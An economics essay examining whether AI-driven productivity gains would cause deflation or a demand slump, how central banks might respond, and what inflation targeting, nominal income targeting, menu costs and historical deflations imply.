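Suppose that sectors with 40 percent of spending cut their prices by 20 percent a year, while the rest raise theirs by 3 percent. In the first year, the price index changes by:

0.40 × (−20) + 0.60 × 3 = −6.2 percent

If people keep buying the same quantities, they spend less and less on the cheap goods, so further price cuts matter less. The table is also based on the assumption that money wages rise by 3 percent a year.

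| Year | Cheap sectors' share of spending at the start | Change in the price index | Change in what an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −6.2% | +9.8% |
| 3 | 29% | −3.6% | +6.8% |
| 6 | 16% | −0.6% | +3.7% |
| 7 | 13% | +0.1% | +2.9% |
| 10 | 6% | +1.5% | +1.5% |

After five years, the cheap sectors' share is about 16 percent and the index falls by only 0.6 percent. A year later it starts to rise, although the cheap sectors are still cutting prices just as fast.

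The other sectors raise their prices because of Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. Similarly, if a nursing home must raise its carers' pay by 3 percent to stop them leaving for other jobs, and each carer looks after no more residents than before, its labour cost per resident rises by 3 percent. People are still better off, since the money they save on cheap goods helps to pay for the care. But growth slows as spending shifts to sectors where productivity doesn't rise, which is one way that very capable AI could produce only ordinary growth.

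Artificial light is an extreme case. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas notes that its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy. One of his readers says use per person rose about 13,000-fold. By those figures, each person's real spending on light fell to about a third of its old level, even though incomes had grown enormously.

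The index keeps falling if people buy enough of what gets cheaper. If they spend a constant 40 percent of their money on it, the index falls by 6.2 percent every year. If halving its relative price leads people to buy four times as much of it relative to other things, its share of spending reaches 70 percent after five years, and the index then falls by 13 percent a year.

Robots could have a similar effect if they reached the remaining sectors. If in year 6 prices in care, building and transport began falling by 5 percent a year, the index would fall by 7.4 percent that year instead of 0.6 percent.

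The cost disease also depends on rising wages. In the Citrini memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and drives for Uber at $45,000. If many people in her position look for work as drivers or carers, pay in those jobs falls, and the prices of rides and care can fall too, even if those jobs aren't automated.

### How a central bank can offset cheaper goods

The 3 percent rise in other prices was an assumption. Technology determines only relative prices, as in the earlier example of software and haircuts. In this case, the cheap goods become about 22 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else. A central bank that wanted 2 percent inflation in the first year could lower interest rates, or buy bonds with new money, until total spending was about 9 percent higher than otherwise. The prices of the cheap goods would then fall 13 percent, while other prices and wages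 would rise 12 percent.

Halperin described a simpler case to the Mercatus Center. One of a town's 100 firms becomes more productive and should charge less relative to the others. To keep the average price stable, the central bank has to get the other 99 firms to raise their prices a little. If they leave their prices alone, the average falls.

The faster the economy grows, the more downward pressure on prices the central bank has to offset. If output grows by 30 percent a year, nominal spending has to rise by about 33 percent a year to keep inflation at 2 percent.

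### Abundant supply and weak demand

A fall in the price level can mean that firms are producing more or that customers are spending less. The table gives an invented example of each. The last row shows the share of a family's income that goes on mortgage payments of $20,000 a year, assuming the income starts at $60,000 and changes in line with total spending.

| | Abundant supply | Weak demand |
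|---|---|---|
| Output | +10% | −4% |
| Total money spending | No change | −10% |
| Prices | −9% | −6% |
| Mortgage as a share of income | 33% | 37% |

When prices fall because supply is abundant, money incomes hold up and buy more, and borrowers can still pay their debts. When prices fall because demand is weak, money incomes fall while debts stay the same, so some borrowers default and firms lay off staff. American prices fell during much of the late nineteenth century while output grew strongly. They also fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but output fell by about as much. A central bank can't tell the two cases apart from the price index alone, so it also has to watch output and money incomes.

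Deflation limits how far a central bank can lower the real interest rate. If prices fall by 6.2 percent a year, cash gains 6.6 percent in buying power, and few people will lend at a much lower real return. This limit does no harm in a boom that everyone shares. In the first year of the example above, if consumption grows in line with wages, impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, the consumption-smoothing formula gives a real rate of about 10 percent, so the nominal rate is about 4 percent. But if workers' fear of losing their jobs held the natural rate at 2 percent, the central bank would need a nominal rate of about −4 percent, which it could not achieve while people can hold cash.

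### The Citrini scenario

The Citrini memo is better known for its account of an economy that produces plenty but runs out of buyers. CitriniResearch, which writes for investors, published it in February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. They called it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the memo, firms lay off office workers and use the savings to buy AI that lets them lay off more. People who have lost their jobs, or expect to, spend less. As sales fall, firms buy still more AI to protect their profits. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, American share prices are 38 percent below their peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent.

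Weak sales normally discourage investment, but CitriniResearch argues that they wouldn't slow spending on AI, because firms would pay for it with the money they save on wages. A company that once spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI might now spend $70 million and $20 million, quadrupling its AI budget while cutting its total costs by $15 million. In this scenario, the lost wages have a large effect on consumption because the best-paid tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Software companies then default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt even the safest mortgages.

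The memo calls the resulting output "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Halperin objects that the income has to go to someone. In the company example, employees lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners, or to its customers through lower prices. Firms would also soon stop making goods that nobody bought, so output could not stay high for years without buyers.

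This rules out Ghost GDP, but the slump could still happen. If the people who gain the $30 million neither spend it nor put it into new investment, total spending falls, and output and income fall with it while remaining equal to each other.

Smith (2026), an economics blogger, complains that the memo has no explicit model, so readers can't see why its economy crashes. He suggests two vaguely plausible reasons, including a financial crisis caused by failing business models, but thinks neither is very likely. The trading firm Citadel Securities also rejected the memo and, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, said it showed ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), Citadel lists the conditions that a lasting fall in demand would require: much faster adoption, AI that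 replaces nearly all labour, no response from governments, hardly any new investment to absorb savings, and no limit on computing power. The investment condition did not hold in 2026, when four companies alone planned to spend more than $700 billion.

Bond yields haven't moved as the memo described either. In its timeline, the 10-year Treasury yield starts falling in late 2026, from 4.3 percent to 3.2 percent over four months, as investors foresee weaker consumption. The actual yield was above 5 percent in early December 2026.

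### When automation could shrink the economy

Imas, an economist, wrote down models to find out when automation could reduce output. In the first, firms produce only what people want to buy, and there is no investment. Households make some basic purchases whatever their income, and spend part of any income on top of that:

output = basic purchases ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners spend 20 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, the two groups together spend 62 percent of extra income. With basic purchases of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

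AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People now spend only 23.5 percent of extra income on average. Imas assumes they already have nearly all they want, so basic purchases rise only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

With the same spending habits, the equation also shows how far labour's share could fall before output did.

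| Rise in basic purchases after prices fall | Labour's share below which output falls |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 26% | 46% |
| 43% | 37% |
| 100% | 6% |

By Imas's own numbers, his conclusion that labour's share would have to collapse for output to shrink holds only if people buy much more as prices fall. In his example they buy only 5 percent more, so output shrinks once labour's share drops from 60 to below 57 percent. If people instead kept spending the same amount on basic purchases, a 30 percent price cut would let them buy 43 percent more, and labour's share could fall to 37 percent before output shrank. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that people run out of things to want.

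He doubts that assumption, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that rapid deflation might tempt people to hold on to their money, but remarkable new products would persuade them to spend it, especially if they expected to have so much later that extra purchases would mean less to them then. This is a good argument about owners, who have money to spend. Laid-off workers without money couldn't buy the new products, though owners' spending could create new jobs if those products still needed human labour.

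The first model also omits investment, which could absorb what owners save. Imas adds it in a second version, where investment starts at 15 percent of output. After labour's share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep the economy at its original size. The interest rate would need to fall a long way to encourage that much investment. If the rate hits a floor first, output drops to about 37.

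Output can also shrink for the opposite reason, because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the capital stock. When software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, so wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, because the capital stock has shrunk by 65 percent. If total money spending stayed the same, prices would rise because there would be fewer goods to buy.

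Imas thinks AI could weaken demand enough to slow growth but probably not enough to reverse it, because the change would take years and governments would respond. He suggests a public fund that owns capital and pays dividends to everyone, which would give displaced workers money to spend.

### Whether lower interest rates would help

In the Citrini memo, rate cuts can't end the crisis, because an AI agent would still do a product manager's job for $200 a month. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that the central bank's response could determine whether automation causes a slump or a boom. In their model, capital takes over more tasks, and its share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save much of their income. If the central bank holds the real interest rate constant, output ends up about 7 percent lower. If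 it sets the rate to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10 percent, and workers consume more than before despite their smaller share of income.

Full employment has a surprising cost, which is higher inflation at first. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the existing wage, so real wages must fall to keep everyone in work. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead. The pricing formula from earlier shows how this works. If money wages don't change and labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, a 1 percent rise in output per worker leaves prices 4.2 percent higher:

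(0.60 ÷ 0.57) ÷ 1.01 = 1.042

In the model, prices fall below their original level only once output per worker has risen by more than 5.3 percent. When it has risen by 10 percent, prices are 4.3 percent lower than at the start. These gains take time because firms first have to build the machines, so unit labour costs can fall from the beginning while prices go up.

Fornaro and Wolf also find that the natural rate rises during the investment boom, then falls because workers' smaller share of income weakens consumption. If the natural rate falls far enough below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate enough to match. In that case, they suggest subsidising employment, which lowers firms' costs and raises workers' incomes. With its rate at nearly 4 percent in late 2026, the Fed has considerable room to cut before reaching that point. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that a central bank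 could cause a rise in unemployment like the one Citrini describes by keeping rates too high. He thinks good monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse, but that sharing out the gains is a job for taxes and public spending.

### What prices show so far

Software should be among the first products to get cheaper, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. American software prices used to fall, but Horwich finds that they have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. The consumer index is misleading because it has included blank storage media such as flash drives, which data-centre demand has made more expensive. Fed economists estimate that storage may explain only about a quarter of the rise in one software index between November 2025 and March 2026. Software firms also have to pay for hardware and AI services, and writing code is only part of the cost of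 developing and selling a product.

The best evidence of falling inflation comes from a study by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski, who compared industries in 24 EU countries using 2024 data on how many firms used AI. Swedroe (2026), in *AI and Inflation*, reports that they found producer prices rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points less where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The link was strongest in services. AI made no significant difference where few firms used it, which fits the idea that prices fall only after rivals adopt the technology too. But the study compares industries at an early stage of adoption, and those that took up AI first may have had lower inflation for other reasons.

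Abo-Zaid finds the opposite in the United States. Industries whose workers do more of the analytical tasks that AI can perform had producer-price inflation about 0.75 to 1 percentage point higher after late 2022. He suggests that the cost of deploying AI and higher profit margins may outweigh the savings at first. The two studies measure different things, since an industry can have many tasks suited to AI before its firms make much use of AI. The American comparison may also reflect the aftermath of the pandemic, when inflation lasted longer in services than in goods.

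Firms' own expectations give mixed evidence on whether AI will slow price rises. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Bank of Italy paper, reports that Italian firms that use AI expect to raise their prices by less than other firms do. Across the euro area, however, the heaviest users expect to raise theirs by more, possibly because they think AI will improve their products.

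Only the price of AI itself, at a given level of ability, has clearly collapsed. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell by more than 99 percent, from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This has little direct effect on consumer prices. If AI accounts for 1 percent of a firm's costs, making it free saves the firm at most 1 percent, and many firms will use the saving to buy more AI or better models. Firms could save much more on the wages and other costs of the work that AI takes over, but they have to reorganise that work first.

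## Whether central banks should let the price level fall

If AI lowers unit costs across much of the economy, a central bank can keep prices rising by 2 percent a year, or it can let them fall. The first policy is inflation targeting, which most rich countries follow. The main alternative is nominal income targeting, under which the central bank keeps total money spending on a steady path and accepts whatever inflation results:

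inflation ≈ growth in money spending − real growth

Suppose money spending grows by 4 percent a year. When real growth is 2 percent, inflation is 2 percent and the two policies are identical. If AI raises real growth to 10 percent, prices fall by about 6 percent a year (5.5 percent with exact compounding). The table also shows interest rates from the consumption-smoothing formula, again with impatience of 1 percent and γ of 1.

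| Real growth | Real rate | Nominal rate if inflation stays at 2% | Inflation if spending grows by 4% | Nominal rate if spending grows by 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% | −6% | 5% |

The last column stays at 5 percent because each extra point of growth raises the real rate by a point and lowers inflation by a point. A central bank with an income target could therefore badly misjudge AI's effect on growth and still set roughly the right interest rate. A bank with an inflation target would have to raise its rate by eight points, and do so in time. But this result holds only when γ is 1 and everyone shares in the growth.

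### The case for keeping inflation near 2 percent

In the standard model of sticky prices, which Guillermo Calvo devised in 1983, firms can change their prices only at random moments. When the price level moves in either direction, some firms adjust and others have to wait. Products that cost the same to make then sell at different prices, and customers buy too much of the cheaper ones and too little of the more expensive ones. A stable price level avoids this waste because few firms want to change their prices.

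That argument supports zero inflation, not 2 percent. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues, 2026) collects 777 estimates of the best long-run inflation rate from 116 studies and finds an average of about 0.6 percent. About 85 percent of the estimates rely on American data, which include no growth close to 10 percent, so the average is a poor guide to an AI boom. The reasons for higher or lower estimates in individual studies are more useful.

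One reason to aim for higher inflation is that employers rarely cut money wages. Suppose AI reduces the demand for translators, whose pay has to fall by 10 percent relative to everyone else's. If average wages rise by 12 percent a year, as they would with 10 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, translators can still get a 2 percent rise. If average wages rise by only 4 percent, translators need a 6 percent pay cut, and employers who can't impose one will lay some of them off. Opatrny and colleagues find that allowing for this resistance to pay cuts raises the estimated optimal inflation rate by about 1.4 percentage points. *Downward nominal wage rigidity and the optimal inflation target* puts the optimal rate above 3 percent in a broad range of cases, and as high as 8.8 percent.

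The problem is worse if AI also reduces labour's share of income. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. If the drop takes four years and employment doesn't change, average money wages would fall by about 3 percent a year under a 4 percent income target. To keep wages steady, the central bank would have to let spending grow by about 7.5 percent a year. Prices would then fall by 2.5 percent a year instead of 6.

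Another reason for positive inflation is the lower bound on nominal interest rates, which exists because people can hold cash. Inflation raises the normal nominal rate, which leaves more room for cuts in a recession. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Wieland estimated that this justifies inflation of 1.1 percent. Andrade and colleagues later found that a permanently lower natural rate moves the best target closer to 2 percent. By the same reasoning, an AI boom that raises the natural rate would weaken the case for 2 percent.

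Errors in measuring inflation make both sides' numbers less certain. Price indices tend to miss improvements in quality and the benefits of new goods, so when measured inflation is 2 percent, true inflation may be about 1 percent. Rapid AI progress could widen that gap. A nominal income target partly avoids the problem, because statisticians can add up money spending without deciding how much better this year's software is than last year's.

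### The productivity norm

Milton Friedman went furthest in supporting deflation. In 1969 he concluded that the nominal interest rate should be zero, because money costs almost nothing to produce but people who hold it give up interest. Prices would then have to fall at a rate equal to the real interest rate, so a real rate of 11 percent would require deflation of 11 percent a year.

In his 1997 book *Less Than Zero*, George Selgin proposes a more moderate rule, the "productivity norm". The central bank keeps spending steady, so prices fall when productivity rises and rise when a war or a bad harvest reduces supply. The blogger elsiejang1 summarises Selgin's objection to stable prices in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*. To stop prices falling when productivity rises, a central bank has to create money. The new money enters credit markets and pushes interest rates below their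 natural level, which encourages firms to start projects that later fail. David Beckworth, the Mercatus Center economist who interviewed Halperin, has applied the productivity norm to AGI. With real growth of 6 percent and spending growth of 4 percent, prices would fall by 2 percent a year.

Selgin's warning about cheap credit applies when a productivity gain surprises the central bank, because inflation drops and the bank cuts its rate to raise inflation again. The warning applies less well to a lasting, expected boom. In the table above, the central bank that keeps inflation at 2 percent sets a nominal rate of 13 percent, and the real rate is 11 percent under either policy. Keeping inflation at 2 percent leads to cheap credit only if the bank fails to notice that the natural rate has risen.

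### One hundred firms

Halperin's town of 100 firms illustrates a different argument, which he developed with Daniele Caratelli in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (2025). They assume that a firm can change its price whenever it likes but must pay a fixed "menu cost" each time. The term covers the work of replacing price labels and the time managers spend deciding what to charge.

Suppose that each price change costs $500 and that costs fall by 10 percent at one of a town's 100 firms. If the central bank keeps money wages steady, the other 99 firms' costs and prices don't change. The productive firm cuts its price by 10 percent, so the town spends $500 on price changes and the price level falls by 0.1 percent.

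To keep the price level stable, the central bank has to raise spending and wages by 0.1 percent. The productive firm then cuts its price by 9.9 percent and the other 99 firms raise theirs by 0.1 percent. Relative prices end up the same as if the bank had let the price level fall, but the town has spent $50,000 on changing prices instead of $500.

Real firms would not pay $500 to raise a price by 0.1 percent. They would include the rise in their next price change, so the true waste is smaller than the example suggests. Caratelli and Halperin therefore also built a more realistic model, in which firms have ups and downs of their own and can sometimes change prices for free. They set its menu costs at about 1 percent of revenue, in line with the 0.6 to 1.2 percent found in studies of supermarkets, a drugstore chain and a manufacturer. In this model, switching from inflation targeting to steady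 money wages was worth as much to households as a permanent 0.32 percent rise in consumption.

The two models of sticky prices lead to opposite policies because they differ on whether large price changes do disproportionate harm. Suppose the relative price of two equally large sectors has to shift by 10 percent. If harm grows with the square of each price change, one sector making the whole change does 10² = 100 units of harm, while two sectors changing by 5 percent each do 5² + 5² = 50. The central bank should then keep the price level stable, so that both sectors share the adjustment. If each change instead has a fixed cost, one change is better than two, and the central bank should let the price level move. Caratelli and Halperin know of no research that measures how harm grows with the size of a price change, so the evidence does not yet show which model is closer to the truth.

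### When AI reaches most firms

AI would lower costs at far more than one firm in 100. The next table shows how many firms must change their prices as the number that benefit rises. It assumes that costs fall by 10 percent at every firm that benefits, and gives the approximate change in the price level in brackets.

| Firms with lower costs | Only those firms cut prices | Price level stays the same | Only the other firms raise prices |
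|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (−0.1%) | 100 | 99 (+9.9%) |
| 50 | 50 (−5%) | 100 | 50 (+5%) |
| 90 | 90 (−9%) | 100 | 10 (+1%) |
| 100 | 100 (−10%) | 0 | 0 |

If 90 of the 100 firms benefit, the central bank minimizes menu costs by letting wages rise by 10 percent. Those 90 can then keep their prices unchanged, and only the other ten need to raise theirs, so the price level rises. If all 100 firms benefit equally, relative prices don't need to change, and a stable price level is best. Caratelli and Halperin derive both results, which weaken the menu-cost argument for deflation if AI raises productivity everywhere at once.

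However, AI is unlikely to cut every firm's costs by the same amount. If it cuts costs by a different amount at each of 90 out of 100 firms, nearly all of those 90 must change their prices whatever the central bank does. The central bank should then let the price level fall, so that the ten unaffected firms can keep their prices unchanged. The menu-cost argument therefore depends on how uneven AI's effects are, as well as on how many firms it reaches.

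Menu costs are only one of Halperin's reasons for favouring something like nominal income targeting. He told the Mercatus Center that sticky wages, fixed debts and incomplete information also point towards it, and he calls it "eclectically optimal". *Basil Halperin on sticky wage models* argues that anyone who thinks involuntary unemployment is central to recessions should start from sticky wages, where the best policy is to stabilise nominal wages. But he concedes that nobody has compared all these frictions directly. The best policy also differs slightly between frictions, and the difference between stabilising wages and stabilising spending could become large if AI shrinks labour's share of income.

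### Whether the lower bound would bind

Nominal income targeting works only if the central bank can set the interest rate that the target requires. If spending grows by 4 percent a year and output by 10 percent, prices fall by about 6 percent, so the nominal rate is about 6 points below the real rate. The real rate must then be at least about 6 percent to keep the nominal rate from falling below zero, and economists disagree about whether it would be that high.

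| View of the real rate with 10% growth | Real rate | Nominal rate with 2% inflation | Nominal rate with prices falling 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the growth, γ is 1 | 11% | 13% | 5% |
| Everyone shares the growth, γ is 0.53, as in the cross-country data | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Frightened workers can buy only safe assets, as in Maresca's 2026 paper | About 0% | About 2% | About −6% |

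In the first row, deflation of 6 percent leaves the central bank as much room to cut rates as it has in ordinary times. In the second, it could barely cut at all in a recession. In the third, the required rate is about −6 percent, which the central bank can't set. Its rate stays near zero, and a saver who holds cash gains about 6 percent a year in buying power even though the natural rate is zero. People save instead of spending, total spending falls below its 4 percent path, and prices fall even faster, which raises the real rate further.

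*Liquidity Traps* describes a negative natural rate as a necessary condition for this kind of slump, which is true when people expect stable prices. If they expect prices to fall by 6 percent, any natural rate below 6 percent is enough. The paper adds that governments may have to step in with fiscal policy if the natural rate stays negative for long, and the same would presumably apply if it stays too low when people expect falling prices.

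A higher income target would avoid the problem. With a real rate of zero and growth of 10 percent, spending would have to grow by at least 10 percent a year to keep the nominal rate from going below zero, and by 12 percent to give the central bank room to cut rates by 2 points. With 12 percent spending growth, prices would rise by 2 percent a year, as under inflation targeting. Two points might still be too little room. Opatrny and colleagues cite research in which the lower bound limits policy up to a third of the time when the normal nominal rate is around 3 percent.

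Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, favours nominal income targeting. He also doubts the models in which AI lowers interest rates, because he finds their assumptions about income distribution implausible. If he is wrong about interest rates, a 4 percent spending target could cause a slump while AI was making the economy more productive. A central bank that wants to let prices fall should therefore first check that real rates have risen, rather than announce the spending path years ahead on the assumption that they will.

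### Price falls before 1914 and in the 1930s

Falling prices were common before the Second World War. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) compares growth in years when consumer prices rose with growth in years when they fell, using data for up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The table gives average growth in output per person.

| Period | Years when prices fell | Years when prices rose |
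|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1928 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1929–1938 | −0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Only the years between the wars show a clear link between deflation and slow growth, and most of that link comes from the Great Depression. The post-war data provide little evidence about long deflations, because prices typically fell for only a year or two and by an average of 1.9 percent. Only four post-war deflations lasted longer, two of them in Japan.

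Selgin's main example is the United States after the Civil War. Prices fell by nearly 30 percent between 1873 and 1896, or about 1.5 percent a year, while output and real wages grew. This resembles the benign deflation he recommends, though productivity was not its only cause. In *Good versus Bad Deflation*, Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish (2004) studied the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913, when all three were on the gold standard. They called the deflation "primarily good", concluding that prices fell both because supply grew and because money was scarce, and that the scarcity did little harm to output.

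The method used by Bordo and colleagues can't show how much of the lasting fall in prices came from productivity. It assumes that productivity gains lower prices only temporarily, because cheap exports bring in gold, which pushes prices back up. Any permanent fall is therefore classed as monetary. They also note that growth sped up in many countries after 1896, when prices began to rise. *Is Deflation depressing?*, by Bordo and Redish, found that the scarcity of money did affect output in Canada, and that the simple division into good and bad deflations was inadequate for this period.

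The 1930s were different because spending collapsed. Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter, so total money spending roughly halved. Hourly pay in manufacturing fell by only a fifth, so it rose about 5 percent relative to consumer prices, even as unemployment rose from 3 to 25 percent. A central bank with a nominal income target would have had to make an enormous effort to raise spending. The Depression is therefore evidence against letting spending collapse, not against letting prices fall while spending grows.

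Neither period shows what would happen in an AI boom if output grew by 10 percent a year while prices fell by 6 percent. In the late nineteenth century, prices in most countries fell by only 1 to 3 percent a year. In the deflationary years between 1920 and 1928, prices fell by an average of 5.8 percent a year, but output per person grew by only 2.3 percent. History does suggest that Beckworth's example, in which prices fall by 2 percent a year, could be harmless.

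### Borrowers

Borrowers can cope with falling prices if their money incomes hold up. If spending keeps growing by 4 percent a year, average money incomes grow as fast as they would have with 2 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation. People who took out mortgages before the AI boom could then repay them about as easily as they had expected.

This holds only for borrowers whose incomes keep up with the economy. A family that earns $60,000 a year and pays $20,000 of it on its mortgage spends 33 percent of its income on the loan. The next table shows that share after ten years of 10 percent annual real growth.

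| | Prices rise 2% a year | Prices fall 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The family's real income grows with the economy | 11% | 23% |
| The family's real income doesn't grow | 27% | 62% |

The second family's income buys as much as before but has fallen to about $32,000 in money terms. Many such families would default. Inflation of 2 percent would have reduced the burden of their debt at the lenders' expense. The danger of deflation therefore depends on how widely AI's gains spread. Borrowers are most at risk if real wages stagnate while owners grow rich, and that outcome could also hold real interest rates down and leave the central bank stuck at the lower bound.

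Caratelli and Halperin cite work by Evan Koenig and Kevin Sheedy that supports income targeting when debts are fixed in money terms. Under an inflation target, a borrower owes the same amount of goods whether the economy booms or slumps, so borrowers bear all the risk. Under an income target, lenders share the risk, because falling prices make debts worth more goods in a boom, when borrowers can afford to repay more, and rising prices make them worth less in a slump. But this reasoning concerns the economy's ups and downs, not a lasting split between people who benefit from AI and people who don't.

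Falling prices could make a new loan easier to repay at first. If the real rate is 11 percent, a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 costs about $40,000 a year with 2 percent inflation, when the nominal rate is 13 percent, but only about $19,500 a year with 6 percent deflation, when the nominal rate is 5 percent. The lender earns the same real return either way. With inflation, the borrower pays much more in real terms in the early years and much less in the later ones.

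Borio and colleagues found no sign that high debt had made past falls in consumer prices more damaging. Falls in property prices did much more harm, especially where households and firms had borrowed heavily. If house prices kept pace with nominal spending, they would rise by 4 percent a year even while the price index fell, and lenders' collateral would hold its value. Regulators would need to watch for falling house prices, which could follow if AI also made houses cheaper to build.

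People also need time to prepare for falling prices. The NBER's 2004 digest of *Good versus Bad Deflation* suggests that deflation got its bad name partly because it mostly came as a surprise. American farmers added to the resentment because they believed that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought. A central bank that had promised 2 percent inflation for decades would have to announce a change well in advance, so that new loans and wage agreements could account for it.

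### Faster price changes by software

AI could make prices less sticky. Halperin mentions the electronic shelf labels that Walmart is introducing, which let a shop change thousands of prices without sending staff round the aisles. Software can also reduce the other main part of menu costs, the work of deciding what to charge. Lenzu expects AI to change how often firms adjust their prices and how closely they follow rivals' prices.

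If changing a price cost nothing, the 99 extra price changes in Halperin's town would waste no money. The standard argument for inflation targeting would also disappear, because no firm would be stuck with an outdated price. The choice between an inflation target and an income target would then depend on wages, debts and the lower bound on interest rates, which software doesn't change directly. Of these frictions, wages and debts provide the strongest reasons to keep money incomes steady, so faster pricing probably strengthens the case for an income target as long as real rates are high.

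Faster pricing could be dangerous, however, when the central bank's rate is at its lower bound. If spending falls and the bank can't cut its rate, slow price changes limit how much deflation people expect. Pricing software that matches every rival's price cut within minutes removes that limit, so expected deflation and the real interest rate could rise together.

Halperin speculates that AI shopping agents might eventually overcome the habit of thinking in money terms, and that payment technology might even make money prices unnecessary. Beckworth doubts that people will give up fixed money contracts. He notes that investors still hold far more ordinary Treasuries than TIPS, although TIPS have offered protection against inflation for decades.

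### Whether lower prices share out the gains

Beckworth told elsiejang1 that letting prices fall would spread AI's benefits more simply than taxing AI firms and handing out the money. But a worker's real wage doesn't have to depend on the inflation rate. With 10 percent growth and a constant labour share, real wages grow by about 10 percent under either an inflation target or the income target. Under the inflation target, wages rise by 12 percent and prices by 2 percent. Under the income target, wages rise by 4 percent and prices fall by 6 percent.

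Falling prices help people with fixed money incomes, such as a pensioner whose annuity doesn't rise with inflation, but the gain comes from whoever promised to pay that income. After ten years of 6 percent deflation, the annuity would buy about 86 percent more, whereas after ten years of 2 percent inflation it would buy 18 percent less.

elsiejang1 raises two further problems. If one company came to dominate AI, it could keep the savings as profit, and prices would not fall with costs. Under a fixed spending path, money wages would then have to grow more slowly to make room for the larger profits. And someone who has lost all their income can't buy even very cheap goods. Competition policy could deal with the first problem and public transfers with the second.

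Halperin likewise leaves redistribution to taxes and public spending. In March 2026, he said he hoped to publish a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity" that summer, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. His published work with Caratelli covers both large and small shocks, but it studies one-off changes in productivity and fluctuations like those in the United States from 1984 to 2019. It does not show whether their policy would still be best if growth stayed at 10 or 30 percent a year.
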